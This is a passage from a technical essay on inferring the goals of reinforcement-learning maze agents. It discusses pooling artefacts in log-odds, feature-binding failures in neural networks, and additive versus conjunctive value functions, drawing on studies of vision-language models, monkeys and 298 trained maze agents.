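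| Agents | Both features | Colour only | Shape only | Neither | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agents | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Shape agents | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Pooled | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The pooled log-odds are 2.94, 0.30, 0.30 and −1.39, which gives a contrast of about 0.95. The contrast in the pooled rates is zero, so converting to log-odds creates the interaction. The log-odds of an average rate differ from the average of the log-odds, so the experimenter should calculate the contrast for each agent first and then average the contrasts.

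Pooling distorts log-odds even when a feature has the same value for every agent. Suppose red adds 3 to the log-odds of two agents, raising one agent's rate from 0.12 to 0.73 and the other's from 0.88 to 0.99. The average rate rises from 0.50 to 0.86, a change of only 1.83 in log-odds. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining medical trials, shows that mixing groups with different baseline risks always shrinks a shared log-odds effect. The amount of shrinkage can differ from cell to cell, so pooled agents with additive goals can show an interaction.

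Real interactions can also cancel when agents are pooled. If half the agents had the red-and-green crossover table above and the other half had its reverse, the pooled rate would be 0.55 in every cell. Effects changed sign between seeds in *Why2Speak* (2026), where three reinforcement-learning runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one behavioural measure. Each effect was statistically significant within its run, but their average is only 0.029.

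Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, simulated a 2×2 experiment in which some participants had an interaction and others did not. With four participants and 400 trials per cell, testing each participant separately detected the interaction more than 90% of the time in those who had it. The usual test on the group average did as well only if all four had it. If even one did not, its detection rate dropped to about 30%. Smith and Little recommend treating each participant as a replication and counting how many show the effect. This is easy with trained agents because each can run thousands of mazes.

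Averages across models are less informative when training supports two different solutions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 small language models per setting to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, some models in one setting scored near 0% and the others scored between 80% and 100%.

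Good performance in training doesn't rule out such differences. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a speech-recognition model trained with six seeds had error rates that differed by 0.04 percentage points on familiar material and by 8.57 on a different collection of recordings. By contrast, *PolyPythias* (2025) compared language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes and found them largely stable, with some exceptions. The variation may be small in some systems, but an experimenter has to measure it.

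### Checks on the encoding

The simplest check is to look at the image the agent receives, at its original resolution and one channel at a time. The experimenter can render the same maze with and without the object. If the two images are identical, the agent could not see the object, so its behavior in that maze is not evidence about its goal.

The next step is to make all the objects equally visible, with the same number of pixels and the same contrast with the background. A black floor hides black objects, and in Brown and Young's mazes, where the walls were black, black influenced the agents' later choices less than any other colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tried grey floors, which made lines visible in all three channels. The difference between red and green lines disappeared, but more agents lost their ability to navigate.

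The two features should be equally visible in training as well as in the test. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that deep networks can rely on a feature that is easy to extract even when another feature predicts the right answer better. An agent may therefore still prefer colour in a test where both features are equally visible, because colour was easier to detect in training.

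To find out which channels matter, the experimenter can treat red, green and blue as three separate factors and test all eight combinations. A smaller set can be misleading. For example, if the objects are only red, green, blue and white, and each channel is coded as −1 or +1, the blue channel equals the product of the other two for all four colours. The experimenter then can't distinguish an effect of blue from an interaction between red and green, which is the confounding that NIST describes.

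The experimenter can test whether the agent responds to each object by presenting it alone. The agent's time to reach the object should be compared with its own time to reach an invisible one, because some agents search efficiently even when they can't see the object. In the maze study, a few took about 38 steps when both objects were invisible, against 96 for random movement. If the invented green-channel agent takes as long to reach a lone red line as an invisible one, it may not detect the line, or it may detect the line but not value it. The experimenter can also remove the line and check whether the network's action probabilities change. If they stay the same everywhere in the maze, the line doesn't influence the agent's choices there.

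The experimenter should repeat the whole crossed test with several seeds and report every agent's table. Brown and Young used one seed per agent and list this as a limitation. Even many seeds can miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one agent in 500 behaves like this, a sample of 20 has about a 4% chance of including one.

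## Failure to bind features to the right object

An agent with a binding failure may detect every colour and shape in a maze but still go to the wrong object because it has matched one object's colour with another's shape. Colour and shape can then interact in the agent's behaviour even if its goal depends only on colour.

Psychologists first described the problem in people. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported that people sometimes see objects that are not there when they have to judge a picture quickly or their attention is overloaded. They called these errors illusory conjunctions. For example, someone shown a green square and a red circle may report a red square (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, 2024).

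Treisman and Garry Gelade had already proposed an explanation in 1980, that the visual system registers colours and shapes separately across the whole scene at once, but combines them reliably only by attending to one object at a time. Search tasks support this. People spot a green circle among red circles immediately, however many red circles there are. But a green L among red Ls and green Ts shares a feature with every other letter, and people take longer to find it when there are more letters.

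### What a sum of features leaves out

Suppose a network represents each feature by a vector: y for yellow, r for red, l for line and g for gem. Suppose also that it represents a maze by adding up the vectors of all the features in it. A maze with a yellow line and a red gem then gives

(y + l) + (r + g),

and a maze with a red line and a yellow gem gives

(r + l) + (y + g).

Because the two sums are equal, the later layers of the network receive the same input in both cases, so the agent must act the same way whatever its goal is. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear, whose features have the same sum as those of a green apple and a red pear. Adding a vector for each object's position doesn't help, because the sum then contains "left" and "right" without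 showing which object is on which side.

A conjunctive code avoids the ambiguity by giving each combination of features its own vector, so "yellow line" plus "red gem" is a different sum from "red line" plus "yellow gem". However, it needs many more vectors: 64 for eight colours and eight shapes, compared with 16 in a code that shares features between objects. Adding ten positions raises these numbers to 640 and 26. A conjunctive code also generalises poorly, since nothing the network learns about red lines carries over to red gems. A network under pressure to generalise may therefore develop shared features and, with them, the binding problem.

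Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much information a list of features omits. Their feature code lists which features are present in an image, and their object code lists which combinations are present. Each test image shows 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, drawn from eight possible colours and eight possible shapes. Specifying an image's objects from scratch takes 39.9 bits. A complete list of the colours and shapes supplies 7.0 of these bits, and the other 32.9 specify which colours go with which shapes.

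### Evidence from models that describe images

Most of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. Campbell and colleagues tested four such models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on the search tasks from human psychology, with 4 to 50 distractors. All four were perfect when the target had a unique colour, regardless of the number of distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The error rates are probably out of date, but the contrast between the two tasks shows that the number of objects alone did not cause the errors.

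Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to list the objects in a scene, and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. A model that mixes up the features could report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets.

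Binding errors suggest that vision-language models share features between objects, since a conjunctive code, which represents each combination of features separately, would not produce such errors. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* by showing the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four colours and comparing its internal representations of all 16 combinations. If the model shares features, its representation of a red L should be moderately similar to those of a red T and a blue L. If it uses a conjunctive code, each combination should resemble only itself. The observed similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the shared-feature pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern. In scenes with 50 letters, the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) went mainly to distractors that shared one feature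 with the target.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained one version of the model to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, and another to answer directly. Both became nearly perfect at finding a single target, but only the version that listed the objects still did well when a scene contained several targets, which should have made the task easier. The direct version had apparently learned a statistical regularity of the training scenes instead of how to search.

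A network can also compute the bindings correctly and then lose them. Many vision networks divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch, and some also produce one summary vector for the whole image. In the network that Huang and colleagues examined, the patch vectors contained 92.2% of the information about which objects were present, and the summary vector contained 48.5%. A linear decoder, which can only add up weighted components, extracted 14.3% from the summary vector. It recovered less than 1% of the information beyond what the features alone supply, so it got almost nothing more from the summary than it would from the plain sum described above.

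*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports a sharper version of this difference. Each image contained one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, and a classifier had to name the target's colour and shape. In a second version of each image, the target swapped its colour, its shape or both with another object, so the totals of each colour and shape stayed the same. A classifier that received the average of all the patch vectors was right about both versions in 3.5% of pairs, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. One that learned which patches to weight was right about both in 93.5%. With the target alone in the image, both classifiers were at least 99.6% accurate.

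Averaging over the network's 729 patches explains the failure. A target touches at most four of them, so changing the target moves the average by about half a per cent of the change in those patches. Changes in the many distractors move it much more.

### How misbinding produces an interaction

Suppose an agent's goal depends only on colour. When one object looks yellow to it, it goes to that object in 95% of mazes, and when both look red, it chooses at random. The distractor is a red gem. The agent never swaps the colours of a line and a gem, but it swaps the colours of two gems in 30% of mazes, consistent with the finding that shared features make binding harder.

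| Test object | Effect of misbinding | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | None | 0.95 |
| Red line | None | 0.50 |
| Yellow gem | Agent takes the distractor for the yellow one in 30% of mazes | 0.68 |
| Red gem | None, because both gems are red | 0.50 |

The rate for the yellow gem is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Yellow therefore adds 0.45 to the rate for lines but only 0.18 for gems, and the interaction contrast is 0.27, or 2.19 in log-odds. An experimenter might conclude that the agent especially values yellow lines, although it gives shape no value. If the distractor were a red line, the agent would confuse the colours of lines instead, and the interaction would change sign, which would not happen if the agent preferred yellow lines.

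### Evidence from reinforcement-learning agents

Direct evidence about reinforcement-learning agents is scarce, and in the best-known result the agent succeeded. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built *Psychlab*, a simulated psychology laboratory in which an agent faces a virtual screen and answers by looking at the target. They trained an agent, UNREAL, on visual search, including search for a combination of features. It became nearly perfect, and its response time did not depend on the number of objects. People were also nearly perfect on the combination search, but their response times grew steadily as objects were added.

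A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to bind features when the reward depends on it, but in many experiments on goals it doesn't. If each training maze contains only one object, as in the yellow-line experiment, an agent that registers "yellow" and "line" without binding them gets as much reward as one that binds them. The agent first needs to bind features in the test, when a second object appears. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) makes the same point about image recognition, where many standard datasets avoid the binding problem by showing one object per picture.

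The yellow-line test could easily produce an illusory conjunction, because the red line and the yellow gem together have both features of the training goal. An agent that could not tell which object was yellow would have gone to each about equally often. The agent that Langosco and colleagues tested usually chose the gem, so its binding did not fail completely, though it may have failed partially. Misbinding would also explain why several of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained had no preference between the two objects, but so would an equal attraction to yellow objects and to lines.

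Other work on such agents is less direct. *Independently Controllable Features* (2017) points out that separate detectors for red, blue, squares and circles are not enough for an agent whose environment contains different objects each time, and describes the problem as mostly unsolved. *Meta-Referential Games to Learn Compositional Learning Behaviours* (2022) gave reinforcement-learning agents a recall task meant to expose a binding problem, but the agents received symbols instead of images. Nearly all the evidence for binding failures therefore comes from people, monkeys and models that describe images, so applying it to maze agents is an inference.

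### Why position is a special feature

Most agents that learn from images use a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every location and produces a map of the results. One unit responds to yellow at a particular place, and another responds to a line there. Their shared position on the map already marks these features as belonging together. Greff and colleagues call such locations "spatial slots".

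Misbinding is a less likely explanation when colour interacts with position than when colour interacts with shape. A red object on the right activates the units for red on the right side of the feature map, and the network has no separate "right" that it could attach to the wrong object. Recognising a shape requires a larger region of the image than recognising a colour, so a unit that responds to lines may also receive the colour of a neighbouring object.

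This protection has limits. Greff and colleagues note that spatial slots suit objects that are well separated and about the size of the region each unit covers. In the largest mazes of the yellow-line experiment, the squares were so small in the agent's image that one unit could easily cover two neighbouring objects. An agent also loses the protection if its network averages the map over all locations, as the classifier with 3.5% accuracy did, before choosing an action. If the view scrolls with the agent, the right side of the image is not the right side of the course, so the agent must use other information to work out where an object is on the course.

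Vision-language models also seem to use position to keep objects apart. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image and a caption that left out one object, and asked it to describe that object. The model's middle layers represented where the missing object was, and later layers represented its colour and shape. In a related task, the model had to name the colour of a given shape. When the researchers swapped the internal position signals of two objects, the model usually named the wrong object's colour. The intervention's success rates ranged from 93% to 99%.

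They then compared images whose objects shared colours and shapes with images of more distinct objects:

| Objects in the image | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, position signal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The position signal was weaker when objects shared features. The last column shows the results after Assouel and colleagues replaced this weaker signal with the average signal from images with distinct objects. The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that a poor position signal causes some of the errors. The researchers don't know why shared features weaken the signal.

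An agent that perceives every object correctly must still connect each object's value with the action that leads to it. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, studied this step in six monkeys that chose between a gamble on the left of a screen and one on the right. Suppose the brain represents the two values, a and b, as a·v + b·w, where v and w are the patterns of activity for value on the left and on the right. If the patterns are the same, values of 3 and 1 give 4v, and so do values of 1 and 3. If v is (1, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), values of 3 and 1 give (3.6, 0.8) and values of 1 and 3 give (2.8, 2.4), so the brain can tell the two cases apart.

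Without noise, any two activity patterns that are not parallel are in theory enough to keep the left and right values apart. With noise, errors become rarer as the patterns approach a right angle. But patterns at a right angle have nothing in common, so what an animal learns about value on the left does not carry over to the right. In recordings from 929 neurons across five brain regions in monkeys, the left and right patterns were clearly different in every region and partly overlapped in four. When the monkeys chose wrongly, the activity tended to look as if the two values had swapped sides. Their goal had not changed on those trials, so an observer who took every choice as a sign of preference would have misread them. A maze agent could make the same kind of error, and its behaviour would then depend on position for a reason unrelated to its goal.

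### Why count is harder

A count is a property of a group of objects, so an agent must first determine where one object ends and the next begins. Greff and colleagues call this segregation and treat it as a separate part of the binding problem. To find three stars among other shapes, an agent must separate the objects, assign a shape to each, and count only the stars.

A network can sometimes do without binding by summing features. If s is the vector for a star and c the vector for a circle, three stars and two circles give 3s + 2c, and a later layer can recover both counts from that sum. But this works only if every star contributes the same amount. If larger stars contribute more, two large stars may give the same sum as three small ones, and an agent that seems to respond to number may be responding to area. The method also fails if the network registers only whether a star is present,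 because the sum then doesn't depend on how many stars there are.

Vision-language models have had trouble counting. In experiments by Campbell and colleagues, accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply for six or more. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape and lowest when all were alike, which fits the idea that similar objects interfere with one another. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained a model on scenes with up to ten objects. Its accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers when it had to answer directly, but it could count up to 15 if it learned to point to each object first. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) reports that three more recent small models correctly answered 39% to 45% of counting questions about photographs, where guessing would give 33%.

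### Single-object and recombination tests

Misbinding requires at least two objects, so the simplest test is to remove the distractor. The agent in the colour-only example would reach a lone yellow gem as reliably as a lone yellow line, and the interaction would disappear. If the interaction remains when the test object is alone, misbinding does not explain it.

A recombination test makes misbinding more likely by splitting the features of the training goal between two objects. Compare two invented agents that learned to find a yellow line. One has a conjunctive goal. It goes to anything it takes for a yellow line in 95% of mazes and to any other object in 5%, but it exchanges the shapes of two objects in 40% of mazes. The other agent binds correctly and has an additive goal, under which yellow and line are each worth 3, all other features are worth nothing, and going to neither object is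 worth 3. The table shows how often each agent reaches the yellow object:

| Objects in the maze | Conjunctive goal with misbinding | Additive goal |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Yellow gem | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Yellow line and red gem | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Yellow gem and red star | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yellow gem and red line | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Both agents often go to the yellow gem when the other object is a red line. An experimenter who ran only that maze could easily mistake the additive agent's approach to a partial match for an illusory conjunction. Comparing the results with those from the maze with the red star distinguishes the two agents. When a red line replaces the star, the misbinding agent goes to the yellow gem much more often, because the line supplies the missing shape. The additive agent goes there less often, because the line is an attractive alternative. An agent that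 has the conjunctive goal and binds correctly would reach the yellow gem in 5% of mazes, whether the other object is a star or a line.

The experimenter should also score matched mazes in pairs, as Michalkiewicz and colleagues did, and count a success only if the agent chooses correctly both before and after two objects swap features. Scoring each image separately can hide a binding failure. The accuracy of their averaging classifier rose by 28.4 percentage points when the number of distractors with the target's shape went from one to three. It fell by 24.9 points when the number with the other possible target shape went from one to three. Michalkiewicz and colleagues interpret this as counting features across the scene. An agent that counted features this way could look competent in mazes where the totals happen to favour the right answer.

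### Crowding, spacing and other manipulations

If misbinding causes the errors, they should increase when objects are close together, numerous or similar. But crowding also causes other kinds of error. When Chodavarapu asked a model whether a given colour was present in simple drawings, a question that requires no binding, its error rate rose from 6% with one shape to 42% with five. Objects in a crowded scene may also hide one another. When Huang and colleagues raised the camera so that objects overlapped less, the share of binding information in a network's representation, beyond what the features supply, rose from 45.0% to 58.7%.

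The search tasks of Campbell and colleagues suggest a control. The experimenter adds the same number of distractors in two conditions. In the first, the target has a colour that no distractor has, and in the second, each distractor shares either the target's colour or its shape. Clutter and poor visibility should affect both conditions, so errors that increase only in the second are much better evidence of misbinding. The distractors must be equally easy for the agent to get past in both conditions.

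An experimenter can also do the reverse, making binding easier and checking whether the errors stop. In one experiment by Campbell and colleagues, the model GPT-4v correctly listed all the features in a set of object pairs in 85% of trials when the pairs were in one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own image. In a maze, the experimenter can move the objects apart while keeping the path to each one the same length, since the agent may otherwise change its choice because one object is further away.

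Showing the objects one after another is riskier because the agent must remember the first. UNREAL had a memory component, but Leibo and colleagues found that it could not learn to tell whether an array of objects had changed after a delay, even with few objects or a short delay. If such an agent still chose wrongly with objects shown in turn, its memory could be the cause. A safer method is to measure how readily the agent approaches each object alone, in separate mazes, and use those rates to predict its choices between pairs. If its choices differ from the predictions mainly when the two objects share or exchange features, that suggests misbinding.

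An experimenter with access to the network can use a decoder to check whether its activity shows which colour is where. Huang and colleagues warn that a decoder can find information that the network never uses, so a positive result does not rule out misbinding in the agent's choices. A negative result may only mean that the decoder read the wrong layer or averaged over locations. Assouel and colleagues used a stronger kind of test when they exchanged position signals, because they changed the activity and recorded what the model then did.

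Further training on mazes with two objects can't replace these tests. It may remove the errors, but it also changes the agent, and the experimenter wanted to know the original agent's goal.

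## A goal that requires both features

An agent that sees every object clearly and binds its features correctly may still show an interaction because of what it values. Let colour be 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one, and let shape be 1 for a line and 0 for a gem. The value of an object, measured from that of a blue gem, is then

v = b1·colour + b2·shape + b12·colour·shape.

The product of colour and shape is 1 only for the red line, so b12 is the value of combining red with the line shape, beyond what each feature adds separately. b12 is also the interaction contrast in value. The formula can describe any agent, because some choice of b1, b2 and b12 fits any set of values for the four objects.

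| Goal | b1 | b2 | b12 | Blue gem | Red gem | Blue line | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conjunctive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Strictly conjunctive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A goal is additive if b12 is zero and conjunctive if b12 is positive. Under a strictly conjunctive goal, an object with only one of the features is worth no more than an object with neither. An exclusive goal is for one feature but not both, so b12 has to cancel the combined value of the two features.

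*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) defines such combinations formally. The reward for "red and a line" is the lower of the rewards for "red" and "a line", and the reward for "red or a line" is the higher of the two. With rewards of 0 and 1, these definitions give the third and fourth rows of the table. Some earlier work had approximated "and" by averaging the two rewards, but the average is an additive goal and gives a red gem half the reward of a red line, when the gem should get none.

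Nangue Tasse and colleagues also explain why an agent can't always build a conjunctive goal from two goals it learned separately. A standard value function records how well the agent can do from each place, which depends on the nearest object that counts as a goal. An agent that knows its way to the nearest red object and to the nearest line may still have no information about the nearest red line.

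### Why rejecting partial matches does not require a conjunctive goal

A designer who wants an agent to seek red lines might add red gems and blue lines to the training mazes as distractors. If the agent learns to ignore both, it seems to need both features. But an additive value with a threshold gives the same behaviour. Suppose red and line are each worth 1, and the agent goes to an object only if the total is above 1.5:

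- red line: 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5
- red gem or blue line: 1 − 1.5 = −0.5
- blue gem: 0 − 1.5 = −1.5

Only the red line has a positive result. The threshold is c in the logistic choice rule, the combined pull of the alternatives. If training multiplies all these numbers by 6, the agent reaches a red line in 95% of mazes, a partial match in 5% and a blue gem almost never. This is very close to what a designer would want, even though b12 is still zero.

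When the red line and a distractor are in the same maze, the agent doesn't need the threshold. The red line scores higher than a red gem by the value of the line shape, and higher than a blue line by the value of red. Training against both distractors therefore gives the agent a reason to value both features, but not to value their combination separately.

Additive values cannot produce an exclusive pattern, in which an agent accepts either feature alone but not both together. Suppose an agent goes to red gems and blue lines but not to blue gems, and accepts any object worth more than a threshold t. If its values are additive, the blue gem is worth 0, the red gem b1 and the blue line b2. The agent rejects the blue gem, so t is at least 0, and it accepts the other two, so b1 and b2 are each above t. The red line is worth b1 + b2, which is more than 2t and therefore more than t, so the agent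 must accept it too. Of the 16 ways to accept or reject the four objects, an additive value with a threshold can produce all except "one but not both" and its opposite, "both or neither".

Psychologists study the same problem with pairs of stimuli. In positive patterning, an animal gets a reward when two odours occur together but not when either occurs alone. In negative patterning, it gets the reward for either odour alone but not for the mixture. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* notes that a single layer of weights with a threshold can solve positive patterning but not negative patterning. In the same paper, a simulation of one pathway in the honeybee's brain learned the positive task but not the negative one. People and animals can learn negative patterning, according to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, so their brains must do more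 than add up the separate effects of the stimuli.

If a maze agent mastered an exclusive task, its goal could not be additive in colour and shape. The goal could still be additive in another feature, such as contrast with the floor, that happens to coincide with the product of colour and shape.

### How a bonus for the combination can arise anyway

Training can still produce a conjunctive term that the reward does not require. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse kernel models, in which the internal features are fixed and learning changes only the weights on them. Such models are a good approximation to some neural networks. For an input with two components, they prove that the output is

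- f1 + f2 + f12 for a combination that occurred in training, and
- f1 + f2 for a new combination of familiar components.

The term f12 is specific to one combination of features and is usually not zero. In these models, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the credit over every active unit. For example, a model might have three equally strong units, one for red, one for line and one for red lines. It could give a red line a value of 1 with a weight of 1/2 on each of the first two units, for a sum of squares of 1/2. A weight of 1/3 on all three gives a sum of only 1/3, so the model learns that solution. A red gem and a blue line then have a value of 1/3 each, and a red line has a value 1/3 higher than their total.

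Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. They derive its size for a task in which the model has to add two numbers, each represented by its own symbol. On new pairs the model's answers are too small by a constant factor:

m = p·S / (1 + (p − 2)·S).

Here S is the share of the representation that belongs to each component, which is 0.5 if no units respond to combinations. p is the number of symbols that occurred in training with every possible partner. If S is 0.4, raising p from 1 to 5 raises the factor from 0.67 to 0.91, so more varied training reduces the leak.

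Three kinds of image network showed the predicted compression when they had to add the values of two pictures. When the pictures were closer together, units in the convolutional networks responded more to combinations, and the compression was stronger. An object's colour and shape are in the same place, so a maze agent would probably have many units that respond to both. But the image networks learned from labelled images, not from reward, and the theory gives no quantitative bounds for deep networks.

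### The evidence from 298 maze agents

Brown and Young provide the best data on whether reinforcement-learning agents add up the values of colour and shape. Their mazes are 8×8 grids in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2, and the agent receives a 128×128-pixel image. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The goal object is black, red or blue and is shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible goal objects.

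Twelve agents each learned one goal over 3 million training steps. Copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with distractors. The test used 24 objects, because Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). With 276 possible pairs and 100 mazes per pair, the 298 agents ran about 8.2 million test mazes in total.

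Separate scores for each object predicted 89.73% of held-out preferences, excluding near-ties, in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. A consistent ranking does not show how colour and shape contribute to an object's place in it, because an agent with an exclusive goal could also rank objects consistently.

Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature. Shape generally had more influence than colour, whereas most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line had seemed to rely on colour. The balance also depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds. These agents clearly valued partial matches, so a strictly conjunctive goal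 does not describe them. But these averages measure main effects, so they can't show whether an agent values a full match more than the separate contributions of shape and colour added together.

The fit of different value functions is more informative. Brown and Young measure the gap between predicted and observed outcomes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

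| Prediction | Values fitted per agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0 | 0.3679 |
| One value per feature, added up | 10 | 0.1247 |
| A free value for every object | 24 | 0.0921 |

Free values reduce the loss from 0.3679, the loss of the random prediction, to 0.0921, an improvement of 0.2758. Additive values reduce it to 0.1247, an improvement of 0.2432, or about 88% as much. Interactions between colour and shape could account for the other 12%, a difference in loss of 0.0326.

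Both losses are computed on the same choices used for fitting, which favours the fit with more parameters. Over all agents, free values use 7,152 parameters and additive values use 2,980. But the extra parameters should give only a small advantage by chance. Four colours and six shapes allow 3 × 5 = 15 separate interaction contrasts per agent. If an agent were exactly additive and followed the logistic rule, fitting these 15 extra numbers to 27,600 test mazes would reduce the loss by only about 0.0003. The observed difference is about a hundred times larger, so chance variation among mazes does not explain it.

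It may still not consist entirely of interactions in value. Even with a free value for each object, the loss is 0.0921, while chance variation with 100 mazes per pair would produce a loss of only about 0.01. The agents' choices therefore depended on something other than a fixed value for each object. For instance, one object may have been on the way to another, or the agent may have mixed up the features of certain pairs. The free values can fit some of these effects, and additive values can look interactive in log-odds if agents sometimes reach objects by accident. A fairer comparison would fit additive and free values to some of the pairs and score them on the rest.

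The 88% is also an average over all pairs of objects, most of which the agent never met in training. A memorization leak would add value only to the training goal, which, for an agent with one goal, occurs in 23 of the 276 pairs, or one in twelve. If the whole difference of 0.0326 came from those pairs, the additive fit would be worse by 0.39 in each of them, which is more than the average loss of a random prediction. So an agent could be additive for nearly all unfamiliar objects and still give the trained combination a large bonus. One could test for this bonus by comparing the free value of each agent's training goal with its value in the additive fit.

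All the agents used the same type of convolutional network and the same training algorithm. Each training history was run with only one seed. Having many similar histories partly makes up for this, but only in the averages.

### Why the model with pairwise terms predicted worse

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's values from its training history alone. Their model simulates how each training stage raises the values of the goal's features. It uses the same 57 parameters for all agents, including a matrix that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much that gain also raises the values of other features. In the fitted model, for example, training on a diamond raises the value of circles about a third as much as it raises the value of diamonds.

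One alternative model has terms for pairs of features, such as "red and cross", and it predicted worse than the main model. That might look like evidence against interactions. However, to limit the number of parameters, Brown and Young removed the spill-over from this version, so it differs from the main model in two ways:

| Model | Spill-over | Pairwise terms | Parameters | Loss | Loss on held-out training histories |
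|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Yes | No | 57 | 0.1513 | 0.1532 |
| Pairwise model | No | Yes | 67 | 0.1605 | 0.1637 |
| Neither | No | No | 12 | 0.1765 | 0.1786 |

The last two rows differ only in the pairwise terms. Adding these terms reduced the loss by 0.016, and by nearly as much on held-out training histories. The pairwise model still did worse than the main one because spill-over was more useful than pairwise terms. Brown and Young did not test a model with both spill-over and pairwise terms.

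However, this is weak evidence for interactions. Of the 55 terms that the pairwise model adds, 10 multiply a feature by itself, which duplicates it. Another 21 combine two colours or two shapes, which never occur together in one object. Only the remaining 24 combine a colour with a shape. Part of the gain may come from the duplicates, because they let a feature's starting value vary separately from its speed of learning. The gain also becomes doubtful when the comparison leaves out the cases where the agent reached neither object. The pairwise model then predicts the preferred object more often (77.29% against 75.26%), but its loss is slightly higher (0.0856 against 0.0823).

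### Summed elements or whole configurations

Brown and Young compare their model to Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 theory of animal learning, and mention John Pearce's rival 1987 theory as a possible source of other models. The two theories differ on whether an animal learns about the parts of a pattern or the pattern as a whole.

In the Rescorla–Wagner theory, every element of a stimulus has its own strength V, and the animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the elements present. After each trial, each of these elements changes by

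ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV),

where λ is 1 if the reward came and 0 if it didn't, ΣV is the summed expectation, and α and β set the speed of learning. If the animal already expects the reward, it learns nothing more.

In Pearce's theory, the whole configuration acquires the strength, which generalizes to other configurations according to their similarity to it. The similarity of two configurations is the fraction of the first one's features that they share, multiplied by the fraction of the second one's features that they share. A red line and a red gem share one of their two features, color, so their similarity is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

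Suppose an agent learns to give a red line a value of 1, and red and line are equally easy to learn. The theories then predict these values:

| Object | Rescorla–Wagner | Pearce |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | 1 | 1 |
| Red gem | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Blue line | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Blue gem | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 1/2 |

An agent that learns as Pearce describes therefore has a conjunctive goal after ordinary training on a single object. This prediction depends on replacing one feature with another. Many animal experiments instead present a light, a tone, or both. The light and the tone each share their only feature with the pair, so each has a similarity to the pair of 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The two halves add up to the value of the pair, so the same theory predicts no interaction after training on the pair. Results from such experiments therefore do not carry over directly to coloured shapes in a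 maze.

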